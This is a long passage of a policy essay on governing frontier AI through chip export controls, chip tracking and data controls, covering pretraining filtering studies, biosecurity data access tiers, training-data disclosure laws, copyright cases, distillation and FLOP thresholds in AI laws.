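Export controls bar Chinese companies from buying advanced AI chips, but for years they didn't clearly bar them from renting the chips in another country. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips (The National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026), and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese firms.

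On 19 November 2026 the United States restricted remote access too. A new Bureau of Industry and Security rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires suppliers to have a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of peak speed, which is typical for training, they would do about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. A company just under the limit would need about two years to repeat GPT-4's training run.

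The rule depends on data centres checking, much as banks do, who ultimately owns each company that rents their chips, including companies that rent on someone else's behalf. If a data centre won't provide this information, the law presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The duty continues after the sale, so a data centre that later takes on a restricted customer also needs a licence. Data centres that already serve restricted customers have 90 days to get one.

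Cloud customer checks are therefore in force as of December 2026, but they are new and vulnerable to legal challenge. The Bureau had previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau had also lobbied for a new law to give it this power, apparently because it thought it needed one. The Bureau now maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023. The AI Overwatch Act's remote-access provisions would give the policy a firmer legal basis.

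The checks also extend the governing of chips to the governing of businesses. A data centre in an allied country now has to investigate its customers for an American agency, even though the chips are already in its building.

### Registers of chips and data centres

A government has to know where chips are before it can steer them or enforce limits on their use. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international register in which makers, sellers and resellers record each transfer of an advanced chip, from the factory to the data centre. Chip factories are so hard to build that nobody could make many unrecorded chips. But the register would reveal how much computing power each country and company has, making it an obvious target for spies.

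A US presidential order of October 2023 created a partial register by requiring companies to report large computing clusters and their locations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The registers that exist in December 2026 are narrower and come from the effort to stop smuggling. The November rule on renting also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US considers the risk of diversion high. Shipments to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller reports them every month. Malaysia plans to make its data centres disclose how many chips they import and how much power they use.

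A register shows where chips are but not how they are used. Some signs of use are visible without inspecting a customer's program. Cloud companies bill by the hour, so they know how much compute each customer has used, which is enough to rule out a very large training run. A cluster that answers users' questions has constant internet traffic, while one that trains a model mostly reads data from its own storage. Sastry and colleagues also discuss chips that would keep tamper-resistant logs, so that a developer could prove what it had run without revealing its code. This technology was still at the research stage when they wrote, and the 2026 rules don't require it.

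### Smuggling and Jensen Huang's testimony

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the clearest public evidence that chips get past the export controls when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled, with our chips in it," he said, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. He said Nvidia had complied with the law and never knowingly diverted chips, and that the diversion happened several sales down the chain, where the company could not follow it.

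Much of the hearing was about Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that bought Nvidia's chips. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, and the Justice Department is investigating too. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after some attempts to inspect its shipments were blocked. Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but was still looking into it, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

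The senators had reasons to doubt Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang. He had resigned in November after reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later. In her opening statement, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, accused him of falsely claiming to have counted all of Megaspeed's chips and said that some were reportedly turning up in Shanghai (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

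The testimony weakens one part of the case for governing AI through chips. A chip is easy to count when it leaves the factory, but after a few resales even the company that designed it may not know where it is.

Nobody has published a reliable total for smuggled chips. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth to China, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* says Senator Mike Rounds's office cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each. At a rough price of $30,000 per chip, $1 billion buys about 33,000 H100s. In one cluster, they could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about three months. So if the charges are true, the smuggled chips may have been enough to train a leading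 model, but only if one buyer got most of them.

### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, the third bill attached to the defence package, responds to this problem. It would direct the Commerce Department to require some way of verifying, such as inspections or location signals, that advanced chips sent abroad have not ended up in a forbidden country.

A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply, which only that chip could have produced. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is elsewhere, because networks are often slow, but a chip that never replies fast enough to confirm it is where it is supposed to be is worth inspecting.

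The industry disputed whether this was practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia partly settled the argument on 30 November, when it announced that companies outside the US whose main business is renting out AI chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report processors' locations for government audits.

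In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out two weaknesses in the version of the bill that the House committee passed in March. It allows "periodic" inspections, which owners may be able to prepare for, whereas nuclear inspectors arrive at short notice. It also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman has no legal training, but both points are plain from the text. As worded, the requirement also appears to cover only chips exported after it begins, so it would miss chips already smuggled.

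Other ways of enforcing rules through hardware are still proposals. Sastry and colleagues list chips that can connect at high speed only to a limited number of others, which would prevent people from combining them into a huge cluster. They also list chips that a regulator could disable remotely, and training runs that can start only if several parties approve. Anyone who could switch off a country's chips would have great power over it, and hackers would target the off switch.

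### Verifying an international agreement

Countries rarely keep to an arms-control agreement unless each can check on the others. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison argued in 2023 that AI is much harder to check than nuclear weapons, because warheads are objects and AI progress happens in people's minds. Sastry and colleagues reply that AI also depends on chips, which can be counted. Countries could declare their data centres, compare the declarations with satellite images and sales records, and let inspectors read logs that show how much compute a training run used but not what the model learned. Nuclear inspectors use similar methods to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning its design.

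Checks of this kind could also prevent countries from overestimating each other. During the Cold War, American politicians wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had many more missiles than the US, and the US built more in response. But as of December 2026, agreements on compute remain proposals, and the best methods for checking compliance without exposing secrets are unproven.

Anthropic's disclosure that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP worried people who work on such agreements. backslashN gives the example of Plan A, a proposal under which developers would publish their algorithmic advances. The proposal assumes this would be safe because inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to use them. If a leading model needs much less compute than expected, smaller clusters outside the inspectors' view become dangerous sooner. Another commenter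 concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

Vladimir Nesov, whose estimates of Claude's training compute appeared earlier, is less alarmed. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and techniques discovered since have made pretraining three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP. On his figures, the most dangerous abilities remain out of reach of a small hidden cluster for now.

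### If strong models need fewer chips each year

How long that lasts depends on how fast training methods improve. Using 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed. The table shows how many H100s it would take in later years to train an equally capable model in 100 days, at the two best-supported estimates of algorithmic progress. The power figures use Sastry and colleagues' estimate of 1.3 kilowatts per chip.

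| Years from now | Compute needed falls 3-fold a year | Compute needed falls 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 chips (37 megawatts) | 29,000 chips (37 megawatts) |
| 1 | 9,600 chips (12 megawatts) | 4,800 chips (6 megawatts) |
| 2 | 3,200 chips (4 megawatts) | 800 chips (1 megawatt) |
| 3 | 1,100 chips (1.4 megawatts) | 130 chips (0.2 megawatts) |

The November export rule's limit, equivalent to about 750 chips, would stop a restricted company from renting enough compute for such a run today. At the faster rate, the limit would no longer prevent the run after about two years, and at the slower rate after a little over three. The rule counts processing performance rather than chips, so better algorithms weaken it but faster chips don't. A regulator who inspects only the biggest data centres would miss the run even sooner, because thousands of ordinary data centres use 4 megawatts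 or more.

Governments could lower their limits every year, but this gets harder as the limits fall. A limit of 130 chips would apply to many universities and hospitals, and Sastry and colleagues advise leaving small-scale computing alone because monitoring it would intrude too much on privacy and economic freedom.

A supporter of chip controls can answer that the table shows only how to match an old model. Leading the field takes far more chips, because companies use most of their research compute for experiments rather than the final training run. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, roughly 2,000 times the 800 in the table. Serving the public also takes many chips. Amazon estimated a few years ago that running finished models accounted for about 90% of the machine-learning work in its cloud. A country short of chips might train a good model but be unable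 to offer it to its whole economy or run tens of thousands of AI researchers.

The case for governing AI through chips is convincing for economic and military competition between states, where scale matters. It is much weaker for terrorism or crime, since someone who wants a model's help with one attack needs to run only one copy. Chip controls can delay small groups from training a model with a dangerous ability, but they can't prevent it.

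Sastry and colleagues accept this and suggest using the delay. The developers with the most chips will usually reach a dangerous ability first, so governments could direct some of those developers' computing power to defences, such as finding and fixing software flaws or detecting new diseases, before the ability spreads. On the figures in the table, defenders would have two or three years. The value of that time depends on whether governments do the work, and the delay disappears if the developer publishes the model or thieves steal it.

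### What the gap between American and Chinese models shows

The US has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, so the gap between the two countries' models might show whether the policy works. Patel estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. This is a rough guide to the gap between the countries, because several of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. That lag looks small given that the controls have been in place for four years.

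OpenAI spent about 23 times as much on research compute in 2024 as Z.ai, a Chinese developer, did in the year to June 2025. If their training runs differed by the same factor, the 2025 formula by Ho and colleagues would put Z.ai about 0.53 points behind (0.168 × ln 23), or about a year of progress at the frontier. The calculation is crude, because Z.ai is much smaller than Alibaba and research budgets are a poor guide to the size of single training runs. But it suggests that a shortage of compute should put a developer more than four months behind.

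Several things could explain why the gap is smaller. Followers need less compute than leaders, partly because Chinese developers can train on American models' answers. Epoch AI suspects that makers of open models tune more heavily for popular benchmarks, which may inflate Chinese models' scores. The controls may also have failed to keep the chips out. A House committee concluded that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips. Other companies rented such chips in Southeast Asia, and Nvidia legally sold China less advanced ones.

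People on both sides of the argument cite the small gap, but it fits either view. Chinese developers had more compute than the rules intended, so the gap doesn't show that compute is unimportant. It doesn't show that the controls were useless either, since nobody knows how far ahead Chinese companies would be with unlimited chips.

The November rule on renting may provide a better test, because it takes effect on known dates and affects compute that Chinese developers rely on. If it cuts an affected company's training compute to a third of what it would otherwise have been, the same formula predicts a loss of 0.168 × ln 3, or 0.18 points. That is about four months of progress and would double the present gap. If the gap hardly changes by the end of 2027, either chips are still getting through or Chinese developers can do without them, and telling which would require data-centre records.

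## The case for governing AI through its data

Chip controls limit every kind of model, including harmless ones. Data controls could be more selective, because a model that never trains on a subject learns little about it. In *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) argue that governments have neglected this possibility. Most law and research on training data deals with harm to the people the data came from, through privacy breaches, copyright infringement or bias. Hausenloy and colleagues ask whether governments could also use data to monitor and limit the most advanced models.

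They list 15 measures and concentrate on five. People who produce data could hide unique strings, called canary tokens, in it. If a model can repeat one, it almost certainly trained on that data. Developers would filter out malicious material, and developers and the vendors who sell them data would have to report on their datasets. Companies would guard valuable datasets, and the programs that generate them, against theft. Vendors would check who their customers are, as American rules now require data centres to do.

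*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) goes further and calls it outdated to think that the risk comes from the largest models, which use the most compute. It argues that regulators should look at a model together with its data, and could start from existing laws on sensitive information.

A government might use data to keep particular knowledge out of models, or to slow AI progress in general. The available tools are much better suited to keeping knowledge out.

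### How data compares with chips

Chips attract regulators because they are visible, countable and easy to withhold, and because few companies supply them. Ordinary text has few of these traits. Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens, at about 4 bytes each, take up 60 terabytes, which fits on three large hard drives that satellites can't detect. Anyone can copy the drives without the owner losing anything, so a government can't take the data back. Tokens are easy to count, but the total is a poor measure of danger.

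Some kinds of data do better. Open Future (2025), an organisation that works on open data, describes data as both abundant and scarce: the whole open web has gone into most generative models, yet access to restricted data still gives a developer an advantage. Governments have most influence over the scarce kinds:

| Kind of data | Who could monitor it | Can someone withhold it? | Who supplies it |
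|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Hardly anyone, once people have copied it | No | Millions of websites |
| New laboratory data on dangerous viruses | Funders and laboratories | Yes, until publication | A limited number of laboratories |
| Training examples written by paid experts | Vendors, through contracts and payrolls | Yes | Mostly a few specialist companies |
| Answers from the leading models | The companies that sell access | Partly, by closing accounts | A handful of developers |

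Synthetic data weakens even this influence, since developers can make it themselves. Thakur and Hausenloy, in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data*, warn that it could undermine the governance of both data and compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) concludes that data is unlikely to be the main obstacle to progress at the frontier, but that controls on data could still work if a risky ability turns out to need data from a specialised source. This seems right, and it makes controlling data a poor way to slow AI as a whole.

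### Deleting dangerous text before training

Developers usually make a model safer after pretraining, by teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. The model still has the dangerous knowledge, and if its parameters are public, anyone can make that knowledge accessible again with further training, called fine-tuning. Existing safeguards of this kind fail within several hundred fine-tuning steps, and often far fewer.

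*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that had never learned the material would resist tampering for longer. The team, mainly from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter transformers from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens drawn mostly from DataComp-LM web data. By the 6ND rule, each model took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP to train, less than 1/4,000 of a 10²⁶ FLOP run.

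The team built a two-stage filter. First, a language model extracted telltale terms from 24,453 documents on worrying areas of biology, and a simple program flagged every training document that contained at least two of them, which was 8.4% of the main collection. A small neural network, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, then identified which flagged documents really dealt with the dangerous subjects. Together, the two stages used less than 1% as much compute as training the model. In the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and deleted every flagged document.

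To measure the effect, the team used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Filtering barely changed their scores on unrelated subjects and common-sense reasoning.

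The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text it had removed. The models substantially resisted relearning it over 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the best earlier safeguards had lasted. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled a rival safeguard but did not teach the filtered models dangerous biology.

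Filtering does not stop a model from using information it is given, as O'Brien and colleagues show. They wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and gave the models each paper's abstract along with the question, and the filtered models answered well. A model that can search the web may therefore make up for much of what it never learned, although a person with the same search engine could find the information too. A second safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, stopped models from using supplied information this way. None of the safeguards the team tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

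Filtering also seems to work on knowledge but not on behaviour. Other researchers who removed toxic text from training sets sometimes produced models that were easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small set of documents, while a willingness to be rude or to comply with a bad request needs no particular facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that filtering works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

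The models were also weak. The team stopped training once the models got half of the original WMDP-Bio questions right, and never taught them to follow instructions, so the experiment can't show how a filtered frontier model would behave.

### What filtering costs, and how to undo it

Biology that helps people make weapons can also help them make vaccines, so filtering it out could remove useful knowledge. In the smaller collection that O'Brien and colleagues used for the last part of training, the word list flagged 9.4% of documents, but the second stage confirmed only 5.0%. By that measure, nearly half of what the strict filter deleted was harmless. Filtering didn't lower scores on general subjects, but a loss in advanced biology might show up only in a model capable of advanced biology.

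A developer can reduce this drawback by keeping two versions. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting a filtered model look up sensitive material only when a trusted user is asking. Other researchers are trying to confine dangerous knowledge to a small group of parameters during training, so that they can delete those parameters from the public version and keep them in a version for vetted scientists. Both methods protect useful knowledge as long as the developer keeps the full version private.

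A later test, on protein models, was less encouraging. These models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as language models learn from text, and researchers use them to predict how a mutation will change a protein. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins.

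Filtering worked better as the models grew. From the smallest model to the largest, the score for predicting mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, but by only 0.071 when viral proteins were removed. For all other proteins, the gains were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231. Two earlier studies of ordinary language models found the same trend with size. But most of the measured loss in performance in the largest model came from one family, the retroviruses, which includes HIV. For most other families, the loss was small or too uncertain to confirm.

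Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 14 to 24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which costs at most about $80 on H100 chips. By the 6ND rule, that is less than half a percent of the pretraining compute. Maiwald and colleagues also calculated that O'Brien's much longer attack on a language model would cost about $50 per run. "Resistant" in *Deep Ignorance* therefore means resistant compared with other safeguards, which all cost even less to undo.

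These prices apply only if the attacker already has the right data. WMDP, the set of questions and documents that O'Brien's team used both to filter and to attack, cost over $200,000 to make, and it is a deliberately harmless stand-in for dangerous data. An attacker who had to assemble the dangerous data would need money and expert help, though nobody knows how much. If that data is on a public website, undoing the filtering costs about $80.

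Commercial filters mostly have other targets. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers of Beam, a language model, removed duplicates, sexual material and sensitive personal information, and plan to add detection for individual harms later. Several leading companies had announced filters for harmful content by 2025, but none had published exactly what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result.

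Filtering training data changes what a model knows but barely slows general progress. This makes it easier for companies to accept, as it uses little compute and, so far, has not measurably reduced models' general ability.

### Keeping hazardous biological data off the open web

Filtering dangerous material out of an open-weight model's training data protects people only if attackers can't easily get that material elsewhere, so some researchers want to restrict access to the data itself. At a 2025 meeting for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on rules for genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data that could help AI systems design weapons. The same year, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* suggested that a government or private group could hold sensitive data, let only vetted researchers use it, and track copies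 to trace leaks.

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a scale of five "Biosecurity Data Levels" in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*. A shorter version, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Science*.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing of special concern (the vast majority of biological data) | Open |
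| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with logs and limits on bulk downloads |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread between species and escape detection | Only for people with verified identities |
| 3 | What makes viruses that infect people spread, cause severe illness or resist treatment | Approval of each use, in a secure computing facility |
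| 4 | Which changes make potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural ones | Screening in advance, in a secure computing facility |

In the secure facilities, researchers would send their programs to the data, and only checked results would leave. England's OpenSAFELY system already handles health records this way, though nobody has used such a facility for a very large training run. A model can leak what it trained on, and researchers have got ChatGPT to repeat passages of its training text. For this reason, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls a model a container of data. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore keep the parameters of a model trained on the most hazardous data inside the facility.

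An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would bind company scientists as well as those with government grants. Researchers would get a decision by a fixed deadline and could appeal it. Bloomfield and colleagues added these guarantees because the committees that control access to human genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide, and scientists often can't challenge the decision.

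Much of this data is already public, an obvious objection that Bloomfield and colleagues concede by covering only new data. They think this is enough because the most worrying abilities depend on data from experiments that measure what a mutation does, which is expensive to produce. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026) describes a US National Academies report which found that high-quality biological datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. If most of the dangerous datasets don't exist yet, governments still have time to decide who will see them.

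This reply might be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that several models already predict how well a virus will do from its genetic sequence alone, and sequences are already public. If larger models can learn the rest from sequences, the scale would protect the wrong datasets. The group calls the scale's levels hypotheses and asks for experiments that add or remove particular kinds of data. Maiwald's team, some of whom also worked on the proposal, later did roughly this with viral proteins.

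Outbreaks are the other difficulty, because scientists need data most urgently when a dangerous virus is spreading. The proposal would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. But nobody can recall a dataset after releasing it, so each exemption would permanently reduce the data the scheme protects. Because files cross borders instantly, the controls would also work only if most countries with large biology laboratories joined.

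In the meantime, developers decide for themselves what to leave out. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, a co-author of the proposal, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that there is no expert-backed guidance on which data is risky. Pannu wants legitimate researchers to keep their access, but objects to posting such data where nobody can track who downloads it.

Like filtering training data, restricting biological data shapes what models know. It would not slow general progress, because ordinary language models need little of this data to write code or prove theorems.

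### Making developers say what they trained on

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required companies that release a new general-purpose model in Europe to publish a summary of its training content. Developers of older models have until August 2027. In the European Commission's template, developers list the main public datasets, the kinds of private and licensed data, and the most heavily scraped web domains. They give the amount of text only as a range, and the top range begins at 10 trillion tokens, so Llama 3 and a model trained on ten times as much text would fall in the same range.

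The closest American equivalent is California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026. It requires companies that offer generative AI to Californians to post a high-level description of the datasets used to develop it, including whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material and whether the company bought it. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law, arguing it would expose trade secrets.

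Both laws mainly help people find out whether a company used their work. A regulator can't tell from an entry such as "scraped web pages" whether a model trained on detailed virology. Disclosure alone doesn't remove knowledge from a model or slow anyone down, but it could support filtering if the laws required different information. A developer could report what it filtered out, how much, and how the model then scored on a test like WMDP-Bio. Hausenloy and colleagues want developers and vendors to report confidentially to a regulator. Such reports could include more detail than a public summary without helping competitors.

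### Copyright and consent

Authors and publishers have tried to control training data through the courts. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could legally train on books it had bought, because the use was transformative, but could not keep a library of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claim over the pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. In the same week as the ruling, another judge in the same court ruled for Meta in a similar case, but only because the plaintiffs had presented weak evidence. He thought training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal, since a model can flood the market with competing work.

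Trial judges made these decisions, and the law is still unsettled. American AI companies faced multiple lawsuits over training data in October 2026, CyberScoop reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026).

The $1.5 billion settlement was huge by the standards of copyright law, but Anthropic now spends that much on compute and infrastructure about every two weeks. The ruling also left it legal to buy printed books, cut off their bindings and scan them, as Anthropic had already done with millions. If courts continue to rule this way, copyright will make good text more expensive, which favours rich developers and does little to slow them. A ruling that every author must give permission would matter much more, because no company could negotiate with everyone who has ever written a web page.

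Website owners have meanwhile been refusing access directly. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, checked the rules that 14,000 web domains set for crawlers, the automated programs that collect web pages. Many sites have a robots.txt file, which asks crawlers to stay out of some or all pages. Between 2023 and 2024, sites behind at least 5% of the tokens in C4, a widely used collection of web text, began asking crawlers to stay out of all their pages. Among the most important and actively maintained sources, the figure was at least 28%. Counting restrictions in websites' terms of service, 45% of C4 was off limits.

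Robots.txt is only a request, and a crawler can ignore it. Since July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of websites, has blocked AI crawlers by default on sites that newly sign up. This blocking is harder to get around than robots.txt, but neither method affects copies that developers and public archives already hold.

Even if AI developers obeyed every website that refuses to let its text be used for training, AI would not slow much. If 45% of all usable web text disappeared tomorrow, text would run out only about eight months sooner at the growth rate that Villalobos and colleagues assumed. The refusals do change what models learn, though nobody planned this, because news sites and other well-kept sources close first while spam remains available.

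### Distillation

In late 2026, the training data that governments argue about most is the output of the leading models. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but American companies object when rivals train on their models' answers without permission.

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies say the companies got round bans on Chinese users through resellers known as "transfer stations", and shared subscriptions bought in bulk among teams of developers. They call distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

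Part of the advisory can't be right as written. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used by mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after both. The agencies may mean later versions of V3 and R1. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the improvement in Kimi K3 and credits a new design, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

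The amount of text is small. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic has counted nearly 200 million exchanges. If each produced 1,000 tokens, they would total 200 billion, a little over 1% of Llama 3's training text. These tokens are valuable because they contain worked answers to hard problems, which a follower would otherwise have to get by paying experts or running its own reinforcement learning.

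Model outputs are easier to control than most data. Only a few companies produce the best ones, and those companies bill for every token and can close accounts. The agencies advise them to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, to share information about suspects, and to alter answers subtly when they suspect distillation. Honest customers who looked suspicious would also get worse answers under the last measure.

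Once a model's answers leave the company, they are as easy to copy as any other text. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), foreign developers have been buying logs of conversations that other people had with American models through legitimate accounts. Closing accounts can't stop this trade.

Representative Bill Huizenga's Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian offenders and consider sanctioning them or adding them to the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. It had not passed by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) argued in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* that Congress should act because a longer American lead would leave more time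 to develop AI safely. A milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the federal standards agency, NIST, write voluntary guidance. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open-weight developers rely on.

The practice is hard to define because American companies both use it and object to it. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used models including one of Moonshot's to generate early training data. Companies that trained on other people's books and web pages are also in an awkward position when they object to others training on their output. Their better argument is about safety, since a copied model may have the original's abilities without its safeguards.

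Rules on distillation slow followers but not the leading developers. Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the milder bill, told CyberScoop that rivals can stay 6 to 12 months behind for 5 to 10% of the cost. If that is about right, blocking distillation would make it far more expensive for rivals to stay that close.

The safeguards had already slowed Z.ai and Moonshot by late November, according to The Business Times. Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was due that month but was late. But the November rule on renting chips abroad had just taken effect, and people familiar with the companies expected it to cause further delays. Because the two measures came within months of each other, a wider gap between American and Chinese models in 2027 would not show whether chips or data had caused it.

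Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects losing distilled data to hurt post-training first, and losing computing power to hurt the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models. This distinction could help to separate the two effects, because several Chinese companies publish their pretrained models and outsiders can measure the pretraining loss. If that loss keeps falling while the finished models stall, missing data is the more likely cause, but if the pretrained models also stop improving, a shortage of chips is more likely.

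## Whether a limit on training compute still catches the most capable models

Laws on advanced AI need a rule that picks out the models legislators are worried about, and most use training compute. A developer that trains a model with more than a set number of FLOP takes on extra duties. The more that capability gains come from better algorithms, the more often developers will train strong models with less compute than the threshold and escape the duties.

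### The thresholds and what they trigger

| Law | Applies above | What the developer must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and guard it against theft | In force for new models since August 2025 |
| US executive order of October 2023 | 10²⁶ FLOP (10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Tell the government about the training run, its security and the results of safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
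| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Much the same as in California, with 72 hours to report an incident | Starts in January 2027 |

These laws let a developer train as large a model as it likes, but crossing the threshold brings paperwork and tests. This was deliberate, at least for the American laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) explained that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had mostly backed measures that kept options open or gave better warning, because more ambitious ones seemed out of reach.

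The European threshold of 10²⁵ is a presumption. The Commission can place a model below it under the same duties if it judges the model capable enough, and a developer above it can argue that its model is not that risky. The Commission can also change the number without new legislation. In California, a state department will recommend updates each year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. Among the developers it covers, SB 53 requires only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

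Congress had passed no equivalent by early December 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Because the bill targets what a system can do, a court or regulator would have to decide whether a model qualified, whereas a FLOP threshold only requires counting the operations used in training.

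### How to count a training run

The simplest way to count is from the hardware. An Nvidia H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, and a chip in a large training run manages about 40% of that. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds. One chip therefore does

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

in that time, and it takes about 29,000 such chips to reach 10²⁶. The European threshold takes 2,900.

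Anyone counting this way has to know which number format the run used, because chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers and the laws count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Vladimir Nesov notes in his reply to backslashN that 8-bit arithmetic is usually about twice as fast as 16-bit on older Nvidia chips and 4.4 times as fast on the newest design, Rubin. An inspector who assumed the wrong format could miscount the operations by that factor.

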